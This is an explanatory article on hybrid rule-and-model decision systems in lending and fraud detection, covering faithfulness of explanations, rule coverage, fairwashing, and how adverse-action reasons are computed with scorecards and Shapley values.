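# When Visible Rules Do Not Explain the Decision: Hybrid AI Systems in Credit, Fraud Detection and Language Models

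## Rules, learned scores and faithful explanations

A hybrid decision system combines written rules with a component learned from data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, payment companies use them to stop fraud, and developers of language models use them to block requests that a chatbot should not fulfil. The people affected usually see the rules, or reasons worded like rules, but rarely see the learned component. That component may largely determine how the system distinguishes between cases, so people can form a clear but incorrect understanding of the decision.

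### One application, from form to letter

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan of $12,000. The lender's software first checks three eligibility rules: she must be an adult, have no open bankruptcy and earn at least $24,000 a year. She passes, and her application goes to a statistical model that the lender trained on the records of past borrowers. The model uses about forty items, including her card balances and the age of her oldest account, to estimate an 11% chance that she will default. The lender accepts only applicants below 9%, so it refuses her and sends her a letter with two reasons, "balances too high" and "short credit history".

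The figures are fictitious, but the sequence is ordinary. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student-loan company Earnest, describes underwriting in three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included "Knockout Rules", conditions that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. US law requires a lender that denies credit to send a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supplies a sample with a checklist of stock phrases such as "Credit application incomplete".

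In the example, the three eligibility conditions are the rule layer, the part of a hybrid system made up of conditions a person can read. The default model is the learned component. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody wrote down the steps that lead from forty items to 11%. That 11% is the score, the number the model outputs for one case. The 9% is the threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes.

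People set thresholds for business reasons. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, each bank chooses where in its process to use scores and sets cut-offs based on how much risk it is willing to take. Fraud systems work similarly. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment company Stripe's guide to its fraud tool Radar, payments get a risk score from 0 to 99, and by default 65 marks elevated risk and 75 marks high risk.

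A threshold such as "deny if the estimate is 9% or more" is hard to classify. Anyone who has the score can apply it like any other rule, but it doesn't show how the score was calculated. An applicant who learns that she missed the cut-off still doesn't know why she got 11% and her neighbour got 7%. Under US credit regulation, a lender may not simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which contains the text of the federal rule and its official commentary.

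Not every score comes from a learned component. According to the state, Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a "scorecard" for which people chose both the variables and the weights. Someone with the scorecard could have calculated the result by hand. The settlement nonetheless defines "Artificial Intelligence Model" to cover both scorecards and machine learning, so the label doesn't show which of them a system uses.

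In the loan example, the rules can only refuse, and applicants they don't refuse go to the model. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, designed a system in which rules can decide either way. A case that meets any rule on a positive list gets a positive answer. If it meets none of those but meets a rule on a negative list, it gets a negative answer. Only a case that matches neither list goes to the black box, a model too complex for people to follow. When a rule settles a case, quoting the rule is a true and complete explanation, because the black box took no part in the decision. The share of cases that the rules settle without using the black box is called coverage.

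### Why organisations keep a rule layer

Rules are still needed when a model predicts better, because some limits are legal or contractual and no prediction should override them. A seventeen-year-old may be an excellent credit risk but still too young to sign a loan contract. The CFPB commentary mentions that some lenders' systems automatically deny applicants for being a minor, having declared bankruptcy or having a bad history with the same creditor, and it requires the lender to name the specific factor behind such a denial.

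Rules are also quick to change. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* explains how a business can write its own in a dashboard, for instance to allow every payment from its call centre's internet address, or to request an extra authentication step for new customers. A merchant who spots a problem can respond within hours, without waiting for enough examples to retrain a model. Rules make refusals predictable too, because the same facts will bring the same answer next week. An applicant who knows she falls below the $24,000 minimum can avoid applying.

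These benefits come with drawbacks. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that telling a rejected applicant that an income above $3,000 would have been enough also reveals the bank's private cut-off. A readable rule may also be a bad one. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card until June 2023, which in the state's view created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Still, an outsider who obtains such a rule can see what is objectionable about it, while finding the same problem in forty learned weights would take more work.

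### Faithful and plausible explanations

The applicant with the 11% score reads "balances too high" and believes it because she knows what she owes on her cards. Her belief shows that the explanation is plausible (a reader finds it convincing), but not that it is faithful (it correctly reports what the decision depended on). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers who work on language software to distinguish these two properties, after finding that many of them treated the two as the same or never said which one they were measuring.

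An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Most readers would accept that reason, because steady work ought to matter to a lender. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more elaborate case, in which developers train a second model on explanations written by people and use it to generate an explanation for each of the first model's decisions. The second model learns what explanations sound like, but its training does not guarantee that its text reflects how the first model works.

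Language models that write out their reasoning before answering raise the same difficulty. According to research reviewed in *State over Tokens* (2025), this written reasoning can read like a logical derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation may not capture the computations behind an output.

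An unfaithful explanation matters even when it satisfies the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. Here a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, because a clumsy or confusing explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

Their paper also shows that asking users whether explanations are good cannot establish whether those explanations are faithful. For example, a tool could highlight random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, with the highlights presented as the words the model relied on. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresented the model's reasoning.

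Using a system that people can read directly does not necessarily avoid the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a language model that weight some words above others, which researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. The warning also applies to rule layers, because a readable list of rules does not by itself show that those rules produced the decision.

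Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful one will probably never be found, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. For credit, the standard is fairly demanding. The CFPB commentary requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret this as requiring faithfulness, even though formal tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. They connect the requirement to the original purpose of the notices, which was to discourage discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions. If unfaithful reasons were acceptable, a lender could refuse someone because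 of a protected characteristic and cite something harmless. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule and its commentary remain in effect.

### How true rules add up to a false account

Suppose the lender publishes its three eligibility rules on its website. Each rule is accurate, and the software applies all three to every application. But a reader who takes the list as an explanation of how the lender decides will wrongly predict that the woman gets her loan.

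The opposite mistake is to explain the model when a rule decided the case. Martens and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which may contain several models, logic that turns predictions into actions, and further business rules such as guard rails, black lists and white lists. If the applicant had been seventeen and a minimum-age rule had excluded her, a letter about her card balances might have described the default model perfectly and still given the wrong reason for the refusal. The CFPB commentary covers a similar case, in which a lender combines a credit score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons must come from whichever component the applicant failed. If she passes the score and the officer then refuses her, they must relate to what the officer reviewed. If her score falls into a grey band and the officer refuses her after a further look, they must come from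 both. The commentary was not drafted with machine learning in mind, but the same principle suits any system with more than one stage. The explanation should cover the stage or stages that led to the refusal.

True statements can also mislead by what they leave out. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have received her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. This is true, but the bank withholds a shorter explanation that is also true, which is that the system would have approved her if she had been a man.

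The visible rules in a hybrid system can fail to explain its decisions in four ways. The rules may decide only a few cases and leave the rest to a learned model. They may depend on a model's output, as when a rule compares a model's fraud score with 75. Staff or software may choose or word the stated reasons after the decision, using stock phrases that may not include the real reason. Or the rules may belong to a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, which plays no part in the decisions.

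### Accident and design

Explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish "dark patterns", which designers build to trick people, from "pitfalls", which mislead people unintentionally. In their experiment, participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each available action was. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it more intelligent, because they associated mathematics with logic. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. The researchers had shown the numbers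 in good faith and expected neither reaction, but they think designers who act in good faith are still responsible for looking for such effects.

Deliberate cover is feasible too. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for short rule lists which imitate an unfair model while looking fairer than it is. The program gives each candidate list a penalty and prefers low ones:

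(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Error is the share of cases in which the list and the model disagree. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, K is the number of rules in the list, and β and λ are the weights on unfairness and length.

A rule list can make a model look fairer than it is while still matching most of its decisions. For example, a model might approve 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule list could copy the model except that it refuses ten of the approved men and accepts ten of the rejected women. It would then approve 50 of each, which removes the gap, and still agree with the model in 180 of 200 cases. Its fidelity (the share of cases in which a surrogate matches its model) would be 90%. Using US census data about incomes and Florida records of criminal offenders, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule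 lists that had high fidelity and were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

With β at zero, the same program does an ordinary search for a short, accurate imitation of the model. An auditor with only the finished list cannot tell which value of β produced it. The auditor has to compare the list with the model's decisions, especially where the two disagree, to establish the effect. Establishing intent takes other evidence, such as the value of β, the discarded candidates, or messages from the people who chose the list.

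Effect and intent are also separate in the Earnest settlement. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that employees had to choose their reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu, that versions of this menu omitted some educational variables the models used, and that employees picked another reason when the right one was missing. On intent, the state alleges only that the company "knew or should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which covers carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing. Earnest denies the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting any of them. An incomplete menu would have produced letters with the same wrong reasons whether somebody left the items out deliberately or through neglect.

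## How much of a decision the rules make

Two lenders can publish the same three eligibility rules and rely on them to very different degrees. The rules might produce most of the refusals at one lender and exclude only a few applicants at the other, whom the model would have refused anyway. Telling these lenders apart requires counting decisions as well as reading the rules, and what to count depends on how the system connects the rules to the model.

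### Three ways to connect rules and a model

In the loan example, the rules run first, so once a rule refuses an applicant, the model never sees her case.

A lender can also run the model first and let the rules override it. The model scores every applicant, and a minimum-age rule then refuses a seventeen-year-old however good her score is. If the rules always take precedence, the decisions are the same as when the rules run first, but the lender also has scores on record for the applicants the rules refused and can check what the model would have decided.

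Some hybrid systems let the user choose between a rule's answer and a black box's answer for each case. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) proposes one such design, the companion rule list. An applicant may therefore meet the condition of a rule that played no part in her refusal, because the user chose the black box's answer. Only a record of that choice would show whether the rule or the black box determined the outcome.

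In the last arrangement, a rule tests the model's output, as the lender's 9% threshold does. The model must run before such a rule can apply, so the cases can't be separated into those the rules decided and those the model decided.

### The hybrid rule set, step by step

Much of the research on coverage concerns systems in which the rules run first. It goes back to the hybrid rule set, the design with a positive and a negative list, which Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, built to take over from a black box wherever the black box is "overkill". One of the examples predicts heart disease in three steps:

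1. The system checks two positive rules. One applies to patients under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178, and the other combines a cholesterol level of at least 234 with two further test results. A patient who meets either gets the answer "heart disease".
2. If neither applies, the system checks one negative rule. Patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4 get the answer "no heart disease".
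3. Everyone else goes to the black box.

A 30-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 180 gets an answer at the first step. A 38-year-old with a heart rate of 150 and a cholesterol level of 200 matches no rule and goes to the black box. A 50-year-old with type 2 chest pain would normally get "no heart disease" at the second step, but if her test results also meet the cholesterol rule, the system stops at the first step and answers "heart disease". A full statement of the negative rule therefore includes the condition "and no positive rule applies".

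A search program chooses the rules. It starts with none, repeatedly adds or removes one, and looks for the set that makes this quantity smallest:

error + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × coverage

Error is the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong, including those the black box handles. The weight θ₁ penalises long rule sets, so a very large θ₁ leaves every case to the black box. The weight θ₂ rewards coverage, so a very large θ₂ sends every case to the rules. The program needs the black box's outputs on past cases but does not need details of how the black box works, so the method can be used with any model.

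### What coverage costs

Rules can sometimes take over cases from the black box without reducing accuracy. Wang measured the share of cases that at most five rules could decide before the system became less accurate than the black box alone. The share was about 90% for records of credit-card defaults, but only 10% to 26%, depending on the black box, for predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital.

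It can also reduce accuracy. In the same paper, a neural network used a week of daily data on shares, views and donations to predict with 96% accuracy whether an online appeal for medical costs would fail. When seven rules that used only what was known on the day of launch handled 82% of appeals, overall accuracy fell to 77%. If the network kept its 96% accuracy on the remaining appeals, the rules were right only about 73% of the time, even though quoting a rule would faithfully explain each prediction it made.

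Wang and Lin plotted accuracy against coverage for several datasets. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy stayed almost constant up to about 50% coverage. On records of police stops and of shoppers' responses to coupons, accuracy fell steadily from the start. One census system used two rules to cover 71.6% of people and was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for its black box.

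Those two census rules both predicted an income below $50,000, and the list of positive rules was empty. The rules settled most cases, but the black box made every prediction of a high income. Wang reports a similar system for predicting juvenile delinquency, in which a single rule covered 78% of the young people and cleared all of them. The black box made every prediction of likely delinquency. If the rules only ever give the favourable outcome, they explain none of the unfavourable decisions, even when their coverage is high, so coverage should be counted separately for each outcome.

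The rules also tend to handle the easy cases. Pan and colleagues trained a companion list of four rules on the same juvenile survey. The first rule covered 83.7% of the young people and was right 93.3% of the time, exactly as often as the black box. The next three rules covered small groups, and their accuracy fell to 66.0%, 61.8% and 52.4%, while the black box was right between 67% and 71% of the time on the same groups. A reader who sees only the list might give all four rules equal weight, despite these differences in coverage and accuracy.

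People vary widely in how much accuracy they will give up for a readable answer. Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people, mostly students, and offered them a choice between a rule and a black box, with the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted a relative loss in accuracy of up to 4% to get the rule. At a loss of 5%, roughly another fifth of the participants stopped choosing the rule, but at least 30% still preferred it when it was 25% less accurate.

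### Later work on coverage

The early search programs gave users little control over coverage. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, reran them with identical settings and got very different results. In half of the runs on Florida criminal records, a user who wanted companion rules to cover at least half the cases had to accept coverage of about 75%. Their own program, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum coverage and finds the best rule list that meets it on the training data.

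Ferry and colleagues also distinguish two orders of training, which are separate from the order in which the parts run. Developers can train the black box first and then fit rules to correct some of its mistakes, or they can choose the rules first and then train the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. On two sets of census data, the rules decided about 70% of cases while the combined systems stayed as accurate as the black box alone. On the Florida records, three rules about age and prior offences covered 42.7% of defendants, and the combined system predicted reoffending slightly better than the black box alone. Simple rules can help because they are less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

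*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) extends the idea to decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no questions into end groups called leaves. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers to the black box. Suppose a leaf holds 100 past cases, and its most common answer is wrong for 12 of them while the black box is wrong for 8. If the developers add a penalty of 0.02 errors for each deferred case, deferring counts as 8 + 2 = 10 errors, which is fewer than 12, so the leaf defers. With a penalty of 0.05, deferring counts as 13 errors, so the leaf keeps its own answer. Raising the minimum coverage from 25% to 75% lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points across 15 datasets, depending on the method.

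But average coverage can hide large differences between groups. A system with 50% coverage might give readable rules to all the women and none of the men. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) tested four training methods on three datasets and found coverage gaps between demographic groups, in several cases close to 100 percentage points. The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. In the Florida data, hybrid rule sets generally covered African-American defendants less often than others.

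Jabbar Zare and colleagues then required the groups' coverage to differ by at most five points during training. This also shrank the gaps on new cases, with little effect on accuracy. They also found that equally accurate systems often treat the same person differently. Some use a rule to decide the person's case, while others send it to the black box. The coverage requirement did not help with this, so whether someone gets a readable reason may depend on which system the developers happened to train.

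### Switching one part off

Coverage measures how many cases the rules settle, not whether the rules changed the outcome. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. A rule rejects 500 of them, but the model would have rejected 400 of those anyway, so the rule changes 100 outcomes. The model rejects another 2,500, for a total of 3,000 denials.

Two removal tests can measure what the rule contributes. Each runs the same applications again with either the rule or the model switched off. Without the rule, the model rejects 2,900 people, so only 100 of the 3,000 denials disappear. The rule was necessary for those 100, or 3.3% of denials. If the model is switched off instead, and everyone the rule doesn't reject is approved, 500 denials remain. The rule was sufficient for those 500, or 16.7%, because it produces them without the model.

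| Part of the system | Denials it is sufficient for | Denials it is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 500 (16.7%) | 100 (3.3%) |
| Model | 2,900 (96.7%) | 2,500 (83.3%) |

The sufficient shares add up to more than 100% because 400 applicants fail both the rule and the model. Either failure is enough for a denial, so neither is necessary. A letter that cites the rule gives these applicants a true reason, but if the lender waived the rule, they would still be denied because of the model.

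The 16.7% share measures how often the lender's rule was enough to justify a refusal, while the effect of abolishing the rule is given by the 3.3% share. Neither figure supports a claim that the rule explains most refusals. A public account that described only the rule would leave out the part of the system on which 2,500 refusals depended.

If the rules run first, the model never scored the 500 rejected applicants, so the lender can't run this test from old records alone and has to score them now to find the 400. Those scores may be poor if the model was trained mainly for the cases the rules leave to it. In the second training order that Ferry and colleagues describe, a moderate setting weights a mistake on one of those cases about 2.7 times as heavily as a mistake on a case the rules cover. Without the rule, the lender would probably have trained a different model, and the count of 100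 might also have been different.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. The figure of 500 in the example is based on the assumption that the lender would approve everyone else if it had no model. If the lender would instead send them to a loan officer, the officer would refuse some of them, and the result would show how the model's decisions differ from the officer's.

### When the rules settle everything and the model still sorts

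Coverage is most misleading when a rule's condition is itself a learned score. Suppose another lender has only two rules, "deny if the estimated risk is 9% or more" and "otherwise approve", and denies 3,000 of 10,000 applicants. The rules settle every case, so coverage is 100%. A removal test on the denial rule is misleading too. Deleting the rule eliminates all 3,000 denials, but it also removes the model's only influence on the decision, so the test attributes the model's effect to the rule.

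A more informative test keeps the rules but removes the information in the model's scores. If every applicant gets the same score, the rules treat everyone alike, and there are no differences between decisions to explain. Another option is to shuffle the scores among the applicants at random. The lender still denies 3,000 people, the number set by the threshold, but the model no longer determines which people they are. On average, only about 900 of them were also denied under the original scores, and the other 2,100 or so had been approved.

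A second measure helps detect this kind of hidden sorting. It is the share of cases meeting the stated condition that receive the stated outcome. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call it local sufficiency. It differs from the sufficient share in the removal test, which counts denials that the rule could produce alone. In their example, a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the reason "contains a zebra". If that reason is sufficient, every other photograph with a zebra should also get the label "savannah", even if the program would explain that label by pointing to a baobab tree.

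Suppose a lender refuses loans above $10,000 when the estimated risk is 9% or more, but its letters mention only the size of the loan. Of 4,000 people who ask for more than $10,000, it refuses 1,000, so the condition in the letter has a local sufficiency of 25%. The other 3,000 met the same condition and got their loans, so something the letter leaves out must have separated them from the 1,000.

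If the letter had stated the whole rule, including the score, local sufficiency would have been 100%, even though the model would have done just as much of the sorting. The measure is therefore useful only for conditions that a reader can check. Dasgupta and colleagues require that it be possible to assess whether an explanation applies to a given case, and they would prefer that people could do this themselves. An applicant can check the size of her loan, but she cannot work out her own risk score. The same problem arises when a condition sounds like an ordinary fact but a model determines whether it holds, such as whether a picture contains a certain object.

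A percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the lender refuses 25% of applicants for both larger and smaller loans, loan size does not help predict refusal. If a system approves 97% of all cases, almost any condition will seem to predict approval.

Local sufficiency depends on who applies, so it can change even when the rule and the model stay the same. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. In a recession, more of the people asking for large loans might have scores above 9%, and the share refused could rise from 25% to 60%. The letter's reason would then predict refusals better.

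## How lenders compute reasons from a credit model

The woman who applied for $12,000 received a letter with two reasons, "balances too high" and "short credit history", but the default model had produced only a number, 11%. To produce these reasons, the lender has to find the items in her record that worsened her score and match them to reason codes, the short standard phrases for factors in a score. Finding the items is an almost entirely technical problem, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). Matching them to phrases takes judgement, even where software then applies the lender's choices automatically.

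Computing the reasons always involves a comparison. A card balance of $9,000 is too high only relative to some other balance, so the lender has to choose whose balance to compare it with.

### Points and shortfalls

The comparison is easiest to follow on a scorecard, which gives each answer points, adds them up and checks the total against a passing score. Developers usually derive the points from the records of past borrowers. If 30% of those who defaulted had used more than 80% of their credit limits, but only 10% of those who repaid had, that answer has a weight of evidence of ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10, where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of zero would mean that the answer was equally common in both groups. Developers multiply this value by a coefficient from a regression that takes the other characteristics into account (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence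 for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). They can then rescale the results so that safer answers earn more points.

Because the points are added together, a shortfall on one factor does not depend on the others. The lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The official commentary to Regulation B, the federal rule that requires the letter, describes two benchmarks: the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the average for all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, and discourages listing more than four reasons.

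The main reason can depend on which benchmark the lender uses. For example, a scorecard might give up to 60 points for factor A and 70 for factor B, and an applicant might earn 20 on A and 40 on B. She is 40 points below the maximum on A and 30 below it on B, so by that benchmark A is the main reason. But if people who narrowly passed averaged 30 on A and 65 on B, she is 10 points below their average on A and 25 below it on B, so B is the main reason.

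| Benchmark (points on A and B) | Shortfall on A | Shortfall on B | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (60 and 70) | 40 | 30 | A |
| Average of narrow passers (30 and 65) | 10 | 25 | B |
| Average of all applicants (32 and 50) | 12 | 10 | A |

The maximum is a poor benchmark here, because people who narrowly passed also missed half the points on A and still got their loans. The commentary doesn't list the maximum, and a lender would struggle to argue that it gives results similar to those in the second row. The last row, which also uses fictitious averages, shows that the commentary's own two benchmarks can give different results too. Both sets of shortfalls are correct, but one compares the applicant with people who only just got a loan, and the other compares her with the usual applicant.

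A letter with room for four reasons would probably include both A and B, and few readers would care about their order. But when a scorecard has a dozen factors, the benchmark also determines which ones the letter leaves out.

### Shapley values for boosted trees

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, instead of listing points in a column that a lender can read. Each tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. A single tree may split applicants by card balance and then by the age of their oldest account, so the effect of a high balance can depend on the rest of the record.

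The lender can still compare the applicant with someone who passed, known as the reference. Lenders usually compare the two in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default, because the trees' outputs add up on that scale. The woman's 11% risk has log odds of ln(0.11 / 0.89) = −2.09, and a reference with an 8% risk has log odds of −2.44. The lender must then divide the difference of 0.35 among the items in her record.

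One way to divide it is to start with the reference's record and replace its factors with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the replacements, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. The result for each factor is its Shapley value:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (J − |S| − 1)! / J! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

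J is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor j. The term v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley values of all the factors add up to the applicant's score minus the reference's score.

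On a scorecard, a factor changes the total by the same number of points regardless of the order in which factors are changed, so its Shapley value equals the applicant's shortfall from the reference on that factor. Averaging this value over many references gives the applicant's shortfall from their average, which is what the commentary's method calculates. Shapley values therefore extend the older calculation to models whose factors interact.

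Interactions between factors complicate the attribution. Suppose a model takes 100 points off an applicant's score only if she has both a short credit history and high card use. The applicant has both and the reference has neither. If the reference's values are changed to the applicant's one at a time, starting with credit history, the first change has no effect and the change in card use lowers the score by 100 points. In the opposite order, the change in credit history takes off the 100 points. Each factor's Shapley value is the average, (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. Yet replacing either of the applicant's factors alone with the reference's value would remove the whole penalty.

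This even split can keep an important factor out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. History and card use each get a share of 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the history or the card use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

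Ranking each factor by the effect of replacing it alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose the 100-point penalty applies when *either* factor is present, and the applicant has both. Replacing only one changes nothing, so each factor's individual effect is zero and the letter would omit the penalty. The Shapley values are again 50 and 50, so a lender can't tell from them alone whether correcting one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

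Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. For J factors, each reference requires 2ᴶ mixed records, which is 64 for six factors but more than a trillion for forty, so software uses shortcuts and approximations.

### Which approved applicants to compare with

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, using a known formula for each person's true default risk, and trained a boosted-tree model on part of each set. The model declined the riskiest 20%. For 400 declined applicants in each set, they calculated Shapley values against 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they picked these 50 at random from everyone who had narrowly passed. In another they picked the ones most similar to the applicant, meaning those whose records most often fell in the same leaves of the model's trees as the applicant's.

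Switching between the two versions changed the main reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, with the references fixed, changed it for only about 7%. Models from two other boosted-tree programs produced the same main reason as the original in 94% to 97% of cases. In this simulation, a lender that carefully validated its model but gave little thought to the references would have checked the smaller source of variation.

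One of the declined applicants had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000. The randomly chosen applicants who passed also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had any late account. Compared with this group, late payments contributed 1.87 to the total gap of 1.76 in log odds, and card debt contributed −0.07. One contribution can exceed the total when the applicant's record is better in other respects. The similar applicants who passed all had a late account but used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, card debt contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large, so it is not typical.

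Both answers make sense. The applicant had a serious late payment, unlike most applicants who narrowly passed, and had more card debt than those who narrowly passed with late payments. The Shapley formula does not determine which comparison to use, because the references are an input to it. A lender that preferred to cite late payments could therefore often do so by choosing suitable references, without altering the model or reporting a false number.

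### Groups of related fields

Many fields in a credit record depend on each other. Utilization, for example, is the card balance divided by the limit. If the software copied the applicant's balance into the reference record but kept the reference's limit and utilization, the mixed record would describe an account that cannot exist, and the model's score for it would mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat balance, limit and utilization as one group and replace all three together. They did not check whether combinations across groups were plausible, so some of their mixed records may still be unrealistic.

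Grouping the fields makes the calculation more sensible but does not identify which field the lender should name. A positive share for card debt could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. The applicant with the late account owed $16,229, while similar applicants who passed owed $8,089 on average and had about the same limit. Utilization is therefore a good candidate for the letter, but the evidence for it comes from inspecting the records, because the Shapley calculation gives only the group's total. Any further division of that total would have to respect the arithmetic that links the three fields.

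Adding up the shares of individual fields does not generally give the share their group would get as a single factor. For example, a model might apply a 100-point penalty only if an applicant has a high balance, high utilization and late payments. If the analyst treats these as three separate factors, each gets 33.3 points, so the two card fields, balance and utilization, get 66.7 together. If the analyst first combines the card fields into one group, that group gets 50 points and late payments get the other 50. Card debt then counts as much as late payments instead of twice as much, although the model and the applicant are the same.

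The stated reason can also hide or misstate the direction of an effect. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file counted against this person by 0.40 when the references were random narrow passers. The researchers had deliberately built a risk formula in which younger files were less risky at high utilization. If a lender's only reason code for file age were "short credit history", the letter would wrongly describe this applicant's history as short, even though the calculation was correct. A neutral phrase such as "length of credit history" would be accurate, but most applicants would still guess the wrong direction. Blattner and colleagues note that the regulations do not require lenders to state whether a value was too high or too low.

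Despite these difficulties, lenders have reasons to combine fields. A traditional model might contain one measure of late mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model has separate fields for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Blattner and colleagues found that the better explanation tools often picked different fields for the same applicant, but that most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related fields. However, the letter has room for only four phrases, so the more fields a model uses, the more information the lender leaves out.

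### What a factor adds to the prediction of default

A factor can account for much of the gap in scores but add little information about default beyond what the lender could infer from the rest of the record. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this added information with what they call conditional weight of evidence, the change in the log odds of default when a lender who already knows all the other fields learns one group of fields.

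For example, people who share an applicant's other characteristics might default 10% of the time, and adding the card information might raise the estimate to 20%. The odds go from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence is ln(2.25) = 0.81. The ordinary weight of evidence on a scorecard does not depend on the rest of the file, so high utilization gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent late payments.

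To estimate the new quantity, the researchers trained a second model to predict the full model's probabilities without the card fields, and compared the two models' log odds. In the simulation, where they knew the true values, the typical error ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 across groups of fields. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 when they trained the second model on actual defaults instead. For the age of the credit file, ordinary weight of evidence had the wrong sign. Among applicants who used more than half of their limits, a file younger than four years was evidence of lower risk, at −0.45 on average, but ordinary weight of evidence put it at +0.08. This result comes from a reversal built into the simulation, so it does not show that young files are a good sign in real lending.

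Sudjianto and Burakov explicitly reject using conditional weight of evidence to write the letter, even though it identifies what was informative about the particular applicant. The letter has to explain the score the lender used, including any part of it that adds nothing to the prediction. If two fields record the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, so both have a conditional weight of zero. The model may still have penalised the applicant through both fields, and a letter based on this measure would omit the missed payment.

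A letter can correctly say that a factor lowered someone's score even if that factor adds almost no predictive information beyond the other fields. In the simulation, instalment debt was moderately informative on its own, with an information value of 0.68 (the average weight of evidence among defaulters minus the average among everyone else). Its value fell to 0.01 once the other fields were known.

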